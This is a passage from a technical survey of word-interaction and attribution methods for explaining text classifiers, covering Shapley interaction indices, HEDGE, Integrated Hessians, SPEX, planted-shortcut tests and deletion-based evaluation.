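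*Discovering and Explaining the Representation Bottleneck of DNNs* (2021) describes the index more simply, as how much one word's Shapley value changes when the other word is present rather than absent. *Can We Faithfully Represent Masked States to Compute Shapley Values* (2021) proves that the index also has a Möbius form. In this form, the pair's own term counts in full, terms with one more word count half, terms with two more words count a third, and so on. For the three-word OR rule, this gives −1 + 1/2 = −0.5, as before.

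Tsai and colleagues point out that the Shapley values alone already account for the whole output, so adding these indices to them gives the wrong total. For the OR rule, adding the pair's index of −1 to the two words' Shapley values of 0.5 each gives 0 instead of 1. Their own method, Faith-Shap, finds the word and pair scores whose sums best approximate the output across all subsets of the words, while matching it exactly on the full and empty texts. For the OR rule, it gives 1 for each word and −1 for the pair. On 15-word review excerpts, its pair scores reached a set accuracy after about 890 runs of the classifier, compared with about 3,960 for the Shapley interaction index.

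### Enumerating every combination of words

Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, calculated these quantities exactly for thousands of decisions. They studied two classifiers that receive a text, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option. Laya has public weights, while Jev is available only as a commercial service that rounds probabilities to two decimals. The texts were short Portuguese and English requests to a digital assistant, and the classifier had to choose the user's intent from five options.

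Two Portuguese requests show why a single-word score was not enough. A retrained version of Laya classified "qual é a diferença horária entre a califórnia e nova york", a question about a time difference, with a probability of 0.997, of which the word "horária" alone accounted for 0.995. The same model classified "me notificar sobre os eventos no meu calendário" ("notify me about the events in my calendar") as "calendar_set" with a probability of 0.9999, and no single deletion changed the decision. Changing one word would overturn the first decision, even though its probability is almost as high as the second's.

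Brom and Weigang attribute the second result to redundant evidence, but the model may also have chosen "calendar_set" partly by default. When Brom and Weigang removed the words one after another, the probability barely fell, and the area under its curve was 0.998 out of 1. On an empty text, this retrained model gave the same answer as on the full request in 41.9% of cases, against 20% by chance, and it tended to pick whichever option was most common in its training data. Testing an empty text takes one extra run and helps distinguish the two explanations, because if the model gives the same answer without any words, redundancy among the words may have little to do with it.

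For the exact analysis, they split each request into its words, or into eight stretches of nearly equal length if it had more than eight words. They then ran the classifier on every subset of these units and recorded the log-odds of the chosen option. This took at most 2⁸ = 256 runs per request, with a median of 64. Running every subset for 1,000 requests per language on two versions of Jev cost $2.51 in total.

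### Words and pairs

Brom and Weigang used the complete results for each request to test how far words and pairs explain a decision, fitting a formula with a constant, one number per word and one number per pair. In the four combinations of model and language that they tested with Laya, the formula explained a median of 86% to 93% of the variance across all subsets. Flexibility alone would not produce this fit. For a request with six units, the formula has 22 adjustable numbers for 64 outputs and would explain about a third of the variance if the outputs were random noise.

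The coefficients in the formula have to be fitted, because keeping only the Möbius terms for single words and pairs did worse every time than predicting the average output. In an extreme case, where any one of eight words is enough to make the output 1, the eight single-word terms add up to 8 and the 28 pair terms to −28. Without the larger terms, the formula then predicts −20 for the full text, whose true output is 1. The Möbius terms start from the empty text, and their errors can grow as words are added. Fitting spreads the errors over all the subsets of words.

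These results are encouraging for short texts, but they do not show that single-word and pairwise effects are enough for a 300-word review. Most of the variance comes from texts with several words missing, so a good overall fit can still be inaccurate for small edits to the full text.

Another way to avoid interactions is to build a classifier that adds up separate contributions from each token. When Brom and Weigang tried this with Laya, accuracy fell by 28.7 percentage points in Portuguese and 31.8 in English. The scores did not explain even the new classifier word by word, because most of the evidence was in the special markers and separators.

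### Planted redundant and synergic tokens

Brom and Weigang inserted five invented tokens into Laya's Portuguese training data to test whether a method can identify the type of evidence. One token decided an intent by itself. Either of two others was enough for a second intent. The last two decided a third intent only when they appeared together. Laya learned all three rules in each of three training runs.

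The researchers then checked whether the Möbius terms had the expected pattern. For redundant tokens, they required a negative pair term at least half as large as the smaller of the two single terms, and every redundant test case passed. The expected patterns appeared in only 35% to 38% of the cases with a unique token and 3% to 6% of the cases with synergic tokens.

For the unique token, the cause was saturation. The token alone pushed the probability to 1 within the computer's numerical precision, so the calculation could not separate the token's own effect from its interactions with other words. Each synergic token alone moved the log-odds by a median of 2.4, but the joint term was much larger, at about 17.

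More generally, a rule for labels does not determine how a model combines the words. Suppose the logit is −9 without either planted word and each word adds 6. The logit is −3 with one word and 3 with both, so the classifier follows the AND rule. The words have no interaction in log-odds, but their interaction in probability is +0.86. Experimenters who plant a rule therefore still have to check how the model combines the words.

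Brom and Weigang therefore limit their conclusions to redundant evidence. They scored each method by its F1, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect result:

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Shapley interaction index | 0.901 |
| HEDGE | 0.889 |
| Last entry compared with first entry | 0.773 |
| Exact Möbius terms | 0.632 |
| Bayesian model of words and pairs | 0.300 |

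HEDGE repeatedly splits a text into smaller phrases. Another method subtracts a word's first-entry score from its leave-one-out score. The difference is the sum of all Möbius terms that contain the word and at least one other, so if the word supports the chosen class, a negative value suggests that it is redundant with other words. This method needs only 2n + 2 model runs for n words, but it does not identify which other words are involved.

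The interaction index did better than the exact Möbius terms, even though it used probabilities rounded to two decimals and they used unrounded ones. This is probably because a pair's Möbius term comes from a single context, in which all the other words are missing, while the index averages over many contexts. The index therefore looks like a good tool for finding redundant words in short texts, even when a service returns rounded probabilities. The experiment provides no comparable support for using it to find unique or synergic words.

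### Which word to remove first

Brom and Weigang also compared methods by how quickly the output fell when they removed the units in each method's order of importance. For each request, they ranked that order against every possible order. A score of 1 means no order lowers the output faster, and a random order would average about 0.5.

Ordering words by exact Shapley values scored an average of 0.92 in Portuguese and 0.93 in English, and HEDGE did about equally well. Leave-one-out was one of the two least faithful methods. Shapley values beat it in all six combinations of model and language, by 0.05 to 0.23. Leave-one-out measures only the effect of the first deletion, so it places redundant words late in the order.

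Rounding made leave-one-out worse because most words scored exactly 0, which left their order arbitrary. On Jev, leave-one-out averaged only 0.71 to 0.75, against 0.94 to 0.96 for Shapley values. For 58% to 67% of the units, Jev reported 1.00 both with and without the unit, so the effect in log-odds could be any size. The reported probabilities still proved that removing at least one unit would lower the log-odds in 60% to 70% of decisions, but they identified the most important unit in only 17% to 21% of decisions.

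Statistical methods did not recover the lost information. A Bayesian model's 90% intervals contained the true leave-one-out effect only 55% to 59% of the time. This test used Laya with rounded probabilities because Jev's true values are unknown. The explanations were also less stable than the decisions. Two versions of Jev agreed on about 99% of decisions, but their possible ranges for the leave-one-out effect did not overlap for 10% to 13% of the units.

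Exact enumeration relies heavily on inputs with many words deleted, which read strangely. As a check, Brom and Weigang replaced the missing words with unrelated ones from the training data, and the methods ranked in a similar order. The comparison is therefore less likely to depend on how words are removed, although a request full of unrelated words is also unlike normal text.

### Redundant evidence in documents

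*Jevidence* (Cheng, Geuter and colleagues, 2026) tested leave-one-out on longer texts with the same general type of classifier. It removed whole sentences or table rows instead of words, from documents with a median of 36 such units. Human annotators had marked the passages that supported the answer to each of 3,279 questions, and the paper measured how often a method's top-ranked passage was one of these. It compared leave-one-out with its own method, which learns to predict leave-one-out scores from the model's attention weights.

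On questions where removing a single marked passage lowered the probability of the model's answer by at least 0.05, leave-one-out was only 1.2 percentage points behind the other method on one model and 4.6 behind on another. On the remaining questions, it was 20 to 30 points behind on the first model and 34 to 42 on the second.

The model could answer some of these remaining questions without the document. For those, a leave-one-out score near 0 is correct, and a method that still highlights the marked passage matches the annotators' marking but doesn't describe what the model used. For other questions, the model could also find the evidence in unmarked passages. Leave-one-out fails most clearly on questions where removing any single marked passage changed the probability by less than 0.05, but removing all of them together changed it by at least that much. For some of these, the probability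 may just have been so close to 1 that a large change in log-odds barely moved it. The rest follow the OR rule at the scale of a document, where any one of several passages is enough, and finding them requires removing passages in groups.

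## Finding interacting words in longer texts

A text of 200 words contains 19,900 pairs of words and 2²⁰⁰ subsets, a number with 61 digits. Running the classifier on every subset takes 256 runs for eight words but is infeasible for 200. Testing every pair once, with all the other words in place, is possible but takes 20,101 runs: one for the full text, 200 with one word missing and 19,900 with two missing. Triples would add another 1.3 million. Methods that need fewer runs have to assume where the interactions are, such as between neighbouring phrases or among a small number of words, and they fail when the assumption is wrong.

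### Deleting words until the verdict changes

The simplest search is greedy. It tries deleting each word on its own, removes the one whose deletion lowers the output most, and repeats until the predicted class changes. This works poorly when words are redundant, because deleting only one of them has no effect. Suppose a review's logit is −1, plus 4 if the review contains "amazing" or "superb" or both, plus 0.5 for "charming" and 0.3 for "fun". With all four words, the logit is 3.8, and removing either "amazing" or "superb" alone doesn't change it. The search therefore removes "charming" and "fun" first, then one of the redundant words, and finally the other, which lowers the logit to −1. It deletes four words, although deleting just "amazing" and "superb" would have lowered the logit to −0.2. In a long review, the search could remove dozens of words with tiny effects before it removes the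 redundant pair, and by then the text is very unlike anything in the training data.

Once deleting words has changed the classifier's prediction, the software restores each deleted word in turn and keeps it in the text if the new prediction stays the same. In the example, it restores "charming" and "fun" but leaves out "amazing" and "superb". The words still deleted are all needed to keep the new prediction, but a smaller set may exist, and restoring words in a different order can give a different set.

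Deleting several words at a time avoids the problem at the first step. If each deletion removes a random half of the words, it removes both words of a given pair about one time in four, and all three words of a given trio about one time in eight. When a deletion changes the classification, restoring words narrows down which ones were responsible.

In their 2016 deletion study, Li and colleagues trained a second neural network, called a policy, to find the smallest set of words whose removal changes a classifier's label. The policy uses the classifier's internal representation of each word to choose whether to keep or delete it. The reward is 0 if the label stays the same and 1 divided by the number of deleted words if it changes. Deleting both words of a redundant pair therefore gives a reward of 1/2, while deleting only one gives 0. An extra term penalises switching between "keep" and "delete"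 within a sentence, so the policy tends to delete whole phrases.

Li and colleagues tested the deletion policy on hotel reviews averaging 120 words, where the classifier scored one aspect of the hotel, such as its rooms or location, from 1 to 5. In the published examples, the policy often deleted phrases about the right aspect. It had to delete more words for a bidirectional LSTM than for a memory network, a model that can look back over stored parts of the text, and with the LSTM it sometimes deleted passages about other aspects. Li and colleagues conclude from these few examples that the memory network is the better model. That could be right, but the policy may instead have learned less well from the LSTM's representations, and its deletions are not guaranteed to be the smallest possible.

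Feng and colleagues introduced input reduction in 2018. As Wang, Tuyls and colleagues (2020) describe it in *Gradient-based Analysis of NLP Models is Manipulable*, the procedure repeatedly removes the token with the lowest score and stops just before the prediction changes. The remaining fragment may be only a word or two and make no sense to a reader, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that the model behaves unintuitively. I would first check how the classifier labels an empty text. If it labels almost any short input "positive", input reduction will leave a meaningless fragment of every positive review, and we can learn little from which words remain.

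The two searches answer opposite questions, and the toy rules show why it is worth running both. Take an output above 0.5 as a positive verdict:

| Search | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Fewest deletions that change the verdict | Both words | Either word |
| Fewest words that keep the verdict | Either word | Both words |

These searches can distinguish the two rules, which the Shapley value cannot do because it is 0.5 for each word under both. However, input reduction depends on the saliency scores it uses. When Wang and colleagues added a second network that distorted a sentiment classifier's gradients but left 99% of its predictions unchanged, input reduction kept irrelevant words.

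### Splitting a text at its weakest interaction

HEDGE, the method that did well at finding planted redundant words, assumes that words interact mainly with their neighbours. Chen, Zheng and Ji (2020), in *Generating Hierarchical Explanations on Text Classification via Feature Interaction Detection*, build a tree of phrases from the top down:

1. Start with the whole text as one span.
2. For every possible split of every current span, calculate the Shapley interaction index between the two parts. Use only a few neighbouring spans as context, and replace missing words with the padding token.
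3. Make the split with the lowest interaction.
4. Score each new span by running the classifier on that span alone and subtracting the highest output for any other class from the output for the predicted class.
5. Repeat until every span is a single word.

The first split of a 200-word text needs about 400 runs, since each of the 199 possible splits requires one run with only the left part and one with only the right. Later steps also have to cover different contexts. Two neighbouring spans give four possible contexts, so each candidate split needs up to 16 versions of the text.

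The trees can show why two classifiers disagree. In one example, BERT correctly classified a positive review containing "not a bad", and HEDGE separated out that phrase at the first step. An LSTM classified the same review as negative, and its tree showed that "bad" pushed the prediction toward negative without "not" offsetting it.

The main numerical test does not show whether HEDGE splits the text correctly, because it uses only the scores for single words at the bottom of the tree. Each of these scores comes from running the classifier on one word alone, so a wrong set of splits would give the same result. Chen and colleagues deleted the 20% of words with the highest scores and measured the fall in the predicted class's probability. For BERT on long film reviews, the average fall was 0.411 with HEDGE, 0.355 with sampled Shapley values and 0.335 with leave-one-out. On short reviews the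 three were close, at 0.479, 0.462 and 0.464. Leave-one-out did better than HEDGE when only a few words were deleted.

In a second test, which does concern phrases, Chen and colleagues scattered the words of the most important span at random through the sentence and measured the fall in probability. For BERT, the probability fell by 0.124 on short reviews and 0.103 on long ones. For the LSTM and a convolutional network, it fell by 0.05 or less. Scattering any phrase damages a sentence, so some of this fall may be unrelated to the phrase's importance.

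HEDGE's published formula chooses the split with the lowest signed interaction. Redundant parts have negative interactions, so the formula would separate two redundant phrases before two independent ones. An early split in the tree therefore does not show that the parts are independent. HEDGE also compares only neighbouring spans, which hides interactions between distant words. If "amazing" is in the first sentence and "superb" in the twelfth, their redundancy can affect the first few splits, when the spans are long, but HEDGE never compares the two words directly.

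### Second derivatives

With access to the model's weights, one can look for interactions without deleting any words. The second derivative of the output with respect to two inputs measures how the slope for one changes as the other changes. This derivative is zero if the two words' effects are additive.

Unfortunately, the second derivative is also zero almost everywhere in a ReLU network, because the network's slopes change only where a unit switches on or off. Both toy rules have an interaction, but their second derivatives are zero everywhere except on the line a + b = 1, where the ReLU has its corner. All the interaction comes from that corner, so a second derivative taken at the text itself misses it.

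Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee (2020), in *Explaining Explanations*, solve this in two steps. They first replace every ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve:

SoftPlus(z) = (1/β) ln(1 + e^(βz))

A larger β brings the curve closer to the ReLU. The network needs no retraining, but its output changes slightly. With β = 10, for example, the AND rule gives 0.069 instead of 0 when only one word is present. BERT's GELU units are already smooth, so they don't need replacing.

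The second step applies integrated gradients to its own output. Integrated gradients gives word i a score, and that score is itself a function of the whole text, so the method can also calculate how much word j contributes to it. The result, called Integrated Hessians, is

(xᵢ − rᵢ)(xⱼ − rⱼ) × average of s·t·∂²f/∂xᵢ∂xⱼ

where the average runs over all s and t between 0 and 1, and the second derivative is the one at the point r + s·t(x − r). This point moves along the line from the reference r to the text x and so passes through the corner. Each word also has a main effect, which is its integrated-gradients score minus its interactions with the other words. All the interactions and main effects together add up to the change in output from the reference.

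The method's results looked sensible on sentiment classifiers. DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, classified "this movie was not bad" as positive with 98.2% confidence, and "not" and "bad" had a positive interaction. A convolutional network classified the same sentence as negative with 97.6% confidence, and its main interactions were negative, such as the one between "movie" and "bad". Janizek and colleagues also found that several negative adjectives describing one film interact positively with each other, which is another example of redundancy because each additional adjective adds less.

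The stronger evidence comes from simulated data with known interactions, where the method found the important pairs faster than most alternatives. In one of these tests, a sampled version of the Shapley interaction index did at least as well, but with 500 inputs it would have taken an estimated 1,000 hours to process 1,000 examples. A larger β copies the ReLU network more closely but takes more computation to analyse. Janizek and colleagues show that, for a one-layer network, the number of steps needed for a given accuracy can grow with β².

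The sizes of the scores can be misleading. For the AND rule with a zero reference and a very large β, I calculate a main effect of 0.33 for each word and 0.35 for the pair, although neither word does anything alone. Baniecki, Biecek and Fumagalli (2026), in *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions*, call this leakage. It happens because the method varies both words together along the path, so part of their joint effect is counted in the scores for single words. The sign is still right for both toy rules, so Integrated Hessians looks more useful for finding interacting pairs than for measuring how strongly they interact.

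### Recovering interactions from many partial texts

Interactions can also be estimated by running the classifier on many copies of a text, each with random words removed, and fitting a formula to the outputs. For a 200-word text, a formula with a coefficient for every pair of words needs more than 20,000 runs, unless most of the coefficients are zero. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler et al., 2025) relies on this exception by assuming that a few interactions, each among a few words, determine most of the output. It searches for these interactions without listing all the candidates.

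SPEX describes the classifier by Fourier coefficients, one for every subset of words. To calculate the coefficient for a subset, average the output over all partial texts, counting it as negative whenever an odd number of the subset's words is present. The toy rules have these coefficients:

| Subset | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| No words | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Word a | −1/4 | −1/4 |
| Word b | −1/4 | −1/4 |
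| Both words | −1/4 | 1/4 |

Multiplying the last row by 4 gives the interactions of −1 and 1. In a longer text, the same calculation gives a pair's interaction averaged over all contexts. Kang and colleagues prefer these coefficients to Möbius terms because small errors in the outputs stay small. An earlier algorithm based on Möbius terms failed in practice because it amplified these errors.

SPEX searches for large coefficients using techniques from error-correcting codes, which let a receiver reconstruct a message despite noise. It masks words in patterns that sort the coefficients into 256 groups, and the outputs give only each group's total. Since few coefficients are large, many groups contain just one large coefficient. SPEX then repeats the runs with a fixed set of words switched, restoring those that were masked and masking those that were present. The coefficient changes sign if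 the set contains an odd number of its words. After several different switches, the sequence of signs identifies the words, and the code can correct some wrong signs. SPEX does this for three families of patterns, which helps it separate large coefficients that share a group.

SPEX takes about 3 × 256 × 5 × log₂ n runs for n words, where 5 is roughly the largest number of words allowed in an interaction. That is about 29,000 runs for 200 words and 38,000 for 1,000 words. Testing every pair in the full text takes fewer runs at 200 words (20,101) but far more at 1,000 words (about half a million). Unlike pair testing, SPEX also finds larger groups and averages over contexts.

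Kang and colleagues measured how well the recovered formula predicted the model's output on 10,000 new random maskings of each text. On long inputs, the formula was up to 20% better than methods that score words separately. One of their three tasks was classification, with DistilBERT on film reviews. In the other two, the model answered questions, and the measured output was how readily it would produce its original answer from the masked text. In one of these, with 128 sentences, the strongest three-way interaction was between exactly the three sentences people had marked as necessary.

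Many of the same researchers then reduced the cost. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *ProxySPEX*, noticed that large interactions rarely come alone. If three words interact strongly, the pairs among them usually do too. Among the strongest interactions in 20 film reviews and 20 image captions, over 80% of the subsets with one word fewer were also among the strongest. ProxySPEX uses this pattern as follows:

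1. Mask a random selection of words, about half of them on average, and run the classifier. Repeat this thousands of times.
2. Fit gradient-boosted trees to the results. These are many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of the earlier ones. A tree that has split on one word can split again on another, so it picks up interactions that build on smaller effects.
3. Calculate the Fourier coefficients of the fitted trees exactly, which needs no further runs of the classifier.
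4. Keep the largest coefficients. About 200 were enough in the tests.

ProxySPEX matched SPEX's accuracy with about a tenth of the runs. Butler and colleagues tested it on film reviews of 256 to 512 words, using 2 to 8 times n·log₂ n runs for a review of n words, which is 4,096 to 16,384 runs for 256 words. Fitting the trees also takes time, so the overall speed-up for a small classifier like DistilBERT was only about threefold. On the reviews and the other tasks, removing the words ProxySPEX ranked as most influential changed the output more than removing those a linear model ranked highest.

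The trees can miss an interaction among words when no smaller subset of those words has an effect. For example, a rule might output 1 if exactly one of two words is present. Each word alone has a Fourier coefficient of 0, so splitting on either one doesn't improve a tree's fit. Butler and colleagues confirmed in simulations that the trees do worse on functions of this kind. I doubt that such rules are common in sentiment classification, but a particular classifier could still use one.

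Like the formula that Brom and Weigang fitted to short requests, SPEX and ProxySPEX can fit texts with many words missing well but be inaccurate for small edits to the full text. Testing the strongest interactions directly takes only a few runs.

### Recent work on language models

Several methods from 2026 use token pairs or second derivatives with larger language models, but their results often concern text generation and may not carry over to classifiers.

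Baniecki and colleagues propose meta-attributions, which measure how one token changes another token's score. Any scoring method will do, provided that it works on masked texts. To find the effect of token j on token i, keep i in the text, add the other tokens in every possible order and average how much i's score changes when j arrives. The score that i gets with every other token masked is its individual effect. With the Shapley value as the underlying score, this separates the toy rules cleanly, as a comparison with Integrated Hessians shows:

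| Method | OR, each word | OR, pair | AND, each word | AND, pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Hessians | 0.67 | −0.35 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Meta-attributions of the Shapley value | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |

The pair columns add the two words' effects on each other's scores. With gradient-based scores, these effects can differ, so the method can distinguish the effect of "not" on the score of "good" from the effect of "good" on the score of "not".

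The language experiments explained answers generated by Google's Gemma 3. In a prompt about radiology, "pulmonary" had more influence when "embolism" was present. Baniecki and colleagues also checked how often the method found pairs that people had labelled as interacting, which tests whether the results look sensible, not whether they are faithful. They describe this part as a qualitative showcase of a few prompts. Exact calculation is practical only below about 20 tokens, and longer prompts need sampling.

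*Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues, 2026) uses second derivatives to explain the next token that a language model generates. HETA's score for a token combines three quantities: the share of attention that flows from it to the prediction, the curvature of the output with respect to its embedding, and the change in the prediction when it is masked. HETA does not score pairs of tokens, because it discards the parts of the second-derivative matrix that relate one token's embedding to another's. If two redundant words have saturated the output, both the curvature and the effect of masking one word could be close to zero, and HETA would miss the words as leave-one-out does.

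Pramanik and colleagues report that HETA beat nine other methods, including on a test of whether a method credits the passage containing the answer rather than an irrelevant story. The margin is hard to judge because scores in that test reach 5.10, although the published definition should limit HETA's score to 1. All the experiments concerned text generation, and HETA needs more time and memory than the other methods, particularly on long texts.

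Span interactions are closer to ordinary classification. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* uses the example of fact-checking, in which a classifier decides whether some evidence supports a claim. Pairs of single tokens, such as "USA" and "California", are hard for a reader to interpret. A method from 2023 therefore treats the tokens as a network whose links are their interaction scores, and groups them into phrases with a community detection algorithm. It might link "the most populous county in the USA" in the claim to "Los Angeles County" in the evidence. In the thesis's comparison, span pairs did better than single tokens and token pairs on most measures. But there was a trade-off between matching the phrases that people marked and choosing phrases whose removal lowers the model's confidence, so the most readable phrases are not always the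 ones the model relies on.

### A procedure for a single text

Most users have one puzzling classification and a limited number of runs. For a 200-word text, the costs compare as follows:

| Approach | Runs | What it can find |
|---|---|---|
| Every pair, tested in the full text | 20,101 | Pairs that interact when all other words are present |
| SPEX | About 29,000 | Groups of up to about five words |
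| ProxySPEX | About 3,100 to 12,200 | Groups whose smaller parts also have effects |
| Shortlist of 20 words | About 600 | Pairs within the shortlist |

The shortlist needs no access to the classifier's weights, and it works best with log-odds.

1. **Score the single words twice.** Delete each word from the full text, then run each word alone and compare the result with an empty text. This takes 402 runs. Words that work only together score high in the first test, and words that can replace each other score high in the second. Keep about ten words.
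2. **Add likely partners.** Look for repetitions, synonyms and other words with the same verdict, since any of these could be a duplicate. Then add "not", "never", "hardly" and similar words that appear near a shortlisted word. Stop at about 20 words.
3. **Test the pairs.** Twenty words make 190 pairs, and each needs only one new run, with both words missing. Combine this output with the three already recorded to get the interaction.
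4. **Delete whole groups.** Pair tests in the full text miss redundancy among three or more words. Remove all the suspected duplicates together, then restore them one at a time to see which ones can bring the verdict back.
5. **Confirm the result.** Repeat the joint deletion with a mask token instead of dropping the words. Also delete about 20 random groups of the same size. If many of these lower the output as much, the classifier may only be reacting to damaged text.

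Step 1 misses a pattern that combines the two toy rules. Suppose a review says "3 out of 10" in its first line and again in its last. Deleting one "3" has no effect because the other rating remains, and "3" alone doesn't affect the classifier's output, so every word of both ratings scores 0 in both tests. Deleting whole sentences, singly and in pairs, can find this pattern. A review of 12 sentences needs 12 runs for the single sentences and 66 for the pairs, a small addition to the 600. This is a sensible place to start if the single-word scores are all close to zero.

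## Testing whether a score finds the words the model uses

When saliency methods rank the words of an ordinary review differently, nobody knows which ranking is right. Bastings and colleagues therefore planted tokens that decide the label and checked whether gradient scores, gradient times input, integrated gradients and LIME found them.

### Planting a shortcut

They invented tokens that occur nowhere in the original data and made them decide the label in one of three ways:

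- **Single token.** A text with #0 has label 0 and a text with #1 has label 1.
- **Token in context.** #0 and #1 decide the label only if another special token is also in the text.
- **Ordered pair.** Both #0 and #1 are in the text, and the one that comes first gives the label.

The two-token versions imitate cues like "3 out of 10", in which the order of the words also matters. The procedure is as follows:

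1. Copy some texts from a real dataset, insert the special tokens at random places and set each label as the shortcut dictates. These copies make the dataset 20% larger.
2. For two-token shortcuts, also insert one of the tokens alone into some ordinary texts without changing their labels. The classifier can then learn that one token alone decides nothing.
3. Train one classifier on the mixed data and another of the same design on the original data.
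4. Check that the first classifier uses the shortcut.
5. Score the tokens of new texts that contain the shortcut, and see how high the planted tokens rank.

Step 4 consists of two checks on a test set in which every text contains the shortcut. The classifier trained on the mixed data should get almost everything right, which shows it has learned the rule. The classifier trained on the original data should do no better than chance, which shows the other words don't indicate the label. Both checks succeeded, with the classifiers trained on mixed data scoring at least 99.7% on every test set and those trained on the original data scoring 50%. Learning the shortcut lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by at most 0.6 percentage points, averaged over the three shortcuts.

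Bastings and colleagues measured success in two ways. Precision at k is the share of planted tokens among the k highest-scoring tokens, where k is the number of tokens in the shortcut. Mean rank is how far down the ranking you have to go, on average, to find every planted token. If a method ranks one token of a pair first and the other ninth, its precision on that text is 0.5 and its rank is 9. A perfect method has a precision of 1 and a mean rank of 1 for single tokens or 2 for pairs.

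### Opposite results on BERT and the LSTM

The table gives the precision of two scores on both types of classifier, using Wikipedia comments labelled as toxic or not. The gradient score is the L2 norm of the gradient.

| Texts | Shortcut | BERT, gradient | BERT, gradient times input | LSTM, gradient | LSTM, gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short reviews | Single token | 0.99 | 0.29 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
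| Short reviews | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.58 | 0.50 | 0.76 |
| Short reviews | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.92 |
| Long reviews | Single token | 0.99 | 0.59 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Long reviews | Token in context | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Long reviews | Ordered pair | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.81 |
| Comments | Single token | 0.99 | 0.41 | 0.37 | 1.00 |
| Comments | Token in context | 0.99 | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.68 |
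| Comments | Ordered pair | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.88 |

On BERT, the gradient score had a precision of 0.99 or more on seven of the nine sets. Its mean rank, rounded to a whole number, was perfect on all nine, so when it missed a token, it usually placed that token just below the cutoff. Gradient times input did badly on BERT. On the LSTM, it found every single-token shortcut, but its precision fell as low as 0.35 when the shortcut had two tokens, so a developer who tested it only on single tokens would have greatly overestimated its reliability.

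On long reviews with a token in context, gradient times input did worse than a random ordering. Its mean rank was 212 on the LSTM and 214 on BERT, compared with 161 for the random ordering, so it was placing at least one of the decisive tokens near the bottom of the list. This is probably because a planted token with a negative score falls below all the words that scored about zero.

Averaging the gradient's entries gave precisions of only 0.34 to 0.46 on BERT. Another research group had used this average and found planted single tokens in short reviews 12% to 13% of the time, a low rate that Bastings and colleagues attribute to the averaging.

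The methods that need more computation did not beat the plain gradient score on BERT. Integrated gradients with a zero reference had the same precision, to two decimals, as gradient times input on all nine sets. A mask-token reference helped, but precision still ranged from 0.47 to 0.99, and using 1,000 steps instead of 100 made little difference. LIME scored at least 0.98 on single tokens and 0.59 to 0.88 on pairs, using 3,000 altered copies of each text with missing words replaced by the unknown-word token.

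The gradient score worked very well on BERT but very poorly on the LSTM. Bastings and colleagues guess that BERT's residual connections, which let signals skip past a layer, make its gradients less noisy, but they did not test this. Their guess also would not explain why gradient times input failed on BERT. The layer normalization that Ali and colleagues analysed may be part of the reason, though this is also untested. It makes a word's score roughly equal to the position and segment vectors' scores with the sign reversed, and there is little reason to expect that score to reflect what the word contributed.

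### How far the planted test can be trusted

Bastings and colleagues did not test leave-one-out. The closest method they tested was the version of LIME that drops words. On BERT, it scored 0.94 to 1.00 on single tokens with 3,000 copies but only 0.58 to 0.78 on pairs. LIME deletes many words at once, so these results are weak evidence of how well deleting one word works.

Leave-one-out might do well on two-token shortcuts, since deleting either token breaks the rule. But in the balanced review datasets, the shortcut agrees with the review's own sentiment about half the time. In those reviews, deleting a planted token may barely change the model's output, because the rest of the review supports the same label. Bastings and colleagues also ran a version in which the shortcut always contradicted the original label, and the methods they tested did about as well as before. A trial of leave-one-out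 should report separate results for reviews where the shortcut agrees with the sentiment and reviews where it contradicts it.

Planted tokens are also easier to find than natural cues. They have no other meaning, no exceptions, and embeddings that the classifier learned entirely from texts containing them. With a natural cue such as an actor's name, the rest of the review also affects the prediction, and the classifier may use the cue only sometimes. A method that fails the planted test is therefore a poor choice for finding shortcuts in that type of classifier, but one that passes could still miss subtler cues. The published figures come from one training run per classifier, on English texts with two classes.

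### Deletion curves

Most evaluations use ordinary text and test a ranking by deleting words. One removes the highest-scoring word, then the next, and plots the classifier's output against the number removed. A steeper fall counts as a better ranking. Crothers and colleagues give the usual summary, the area over the perturbation curve:

AOPC = (1 / (L + 1)) Σ [f(x) − f(x with the top k words removed)], for k from 1 to L

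where f is the probability of the originally predicted class and L is the largest number of words removed. The result is then averaged over many texts.

This test favours deletion-based scores. When only one word is removed (L = 1), the fall in output equals the top-ranked word's leave-one-out score, so no method can beat leave-one-out computed with the same removal operator. This advantage can disappear as L grows, because leave-one-out ranks redundant words too low.

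Another version removes words until the predicted class changes and records the fraction removed. Crothers and colleagues define fidelity as 1 minus the average fraction, and a text whose class never changes gets 0. They compared BERT classifiers with RoBERTa, a model of the same type with a different training recipe. On Wikipedia comments the two classified about equally well, with F1 scores of 90.3 and 90.7, but fidelity was 30.4% for BERT and 11.8% for RoBERTa. With BERT, 9% of comments kept their label however many words were masked, compared with 86% for RoBERTa.

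About 91% of the comments in that dataset are harmless, and masking words in a harmless comment should not make it toxic. A classifier should therefore keep predicting "harmless" for these comments as words are masked, but doing so counts against it in the test, so the result does not show that the RoBERTa classifier is harder to explain. Crothers and colleagues conclude that deletion tests can compare explanations of the same model but should not be used to compare models. They also found that the models' internal representations of masked texts move further from those of ordinary texts as masking increases, so the out-of-distribution objection applies most strongly to the later part of a deletion curve.

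### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

Comprehensiveness is how far the output falls when the top-scoring words are removed, and a large fall is good. Sufficiency is how far it falls when only those words remain, and a small fall is good. The two toy rules show why neither number measures the quality of a ranking alone. Suppose a text contains a, b and many irrelevant words, and a method correctly puts a and b at the top. With only the single top word selected, the results are:

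| Test | OR rule | AND rule |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the top word: fall in output | 0 (bad) | 1 (good) |
| Keep only the top word: fall in output | 0 (good) | 1 (bad) |

The same correct ranking passes one test and fails the other under each rule. With the top two words selected, it passes both tests under both rules. An evaluation should therefore vary the number of words selected and compare methods on the same classifier and texts. Even then, a review cut from two hundred words to two is very unlike an ordinary review.

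### Retraining after removal

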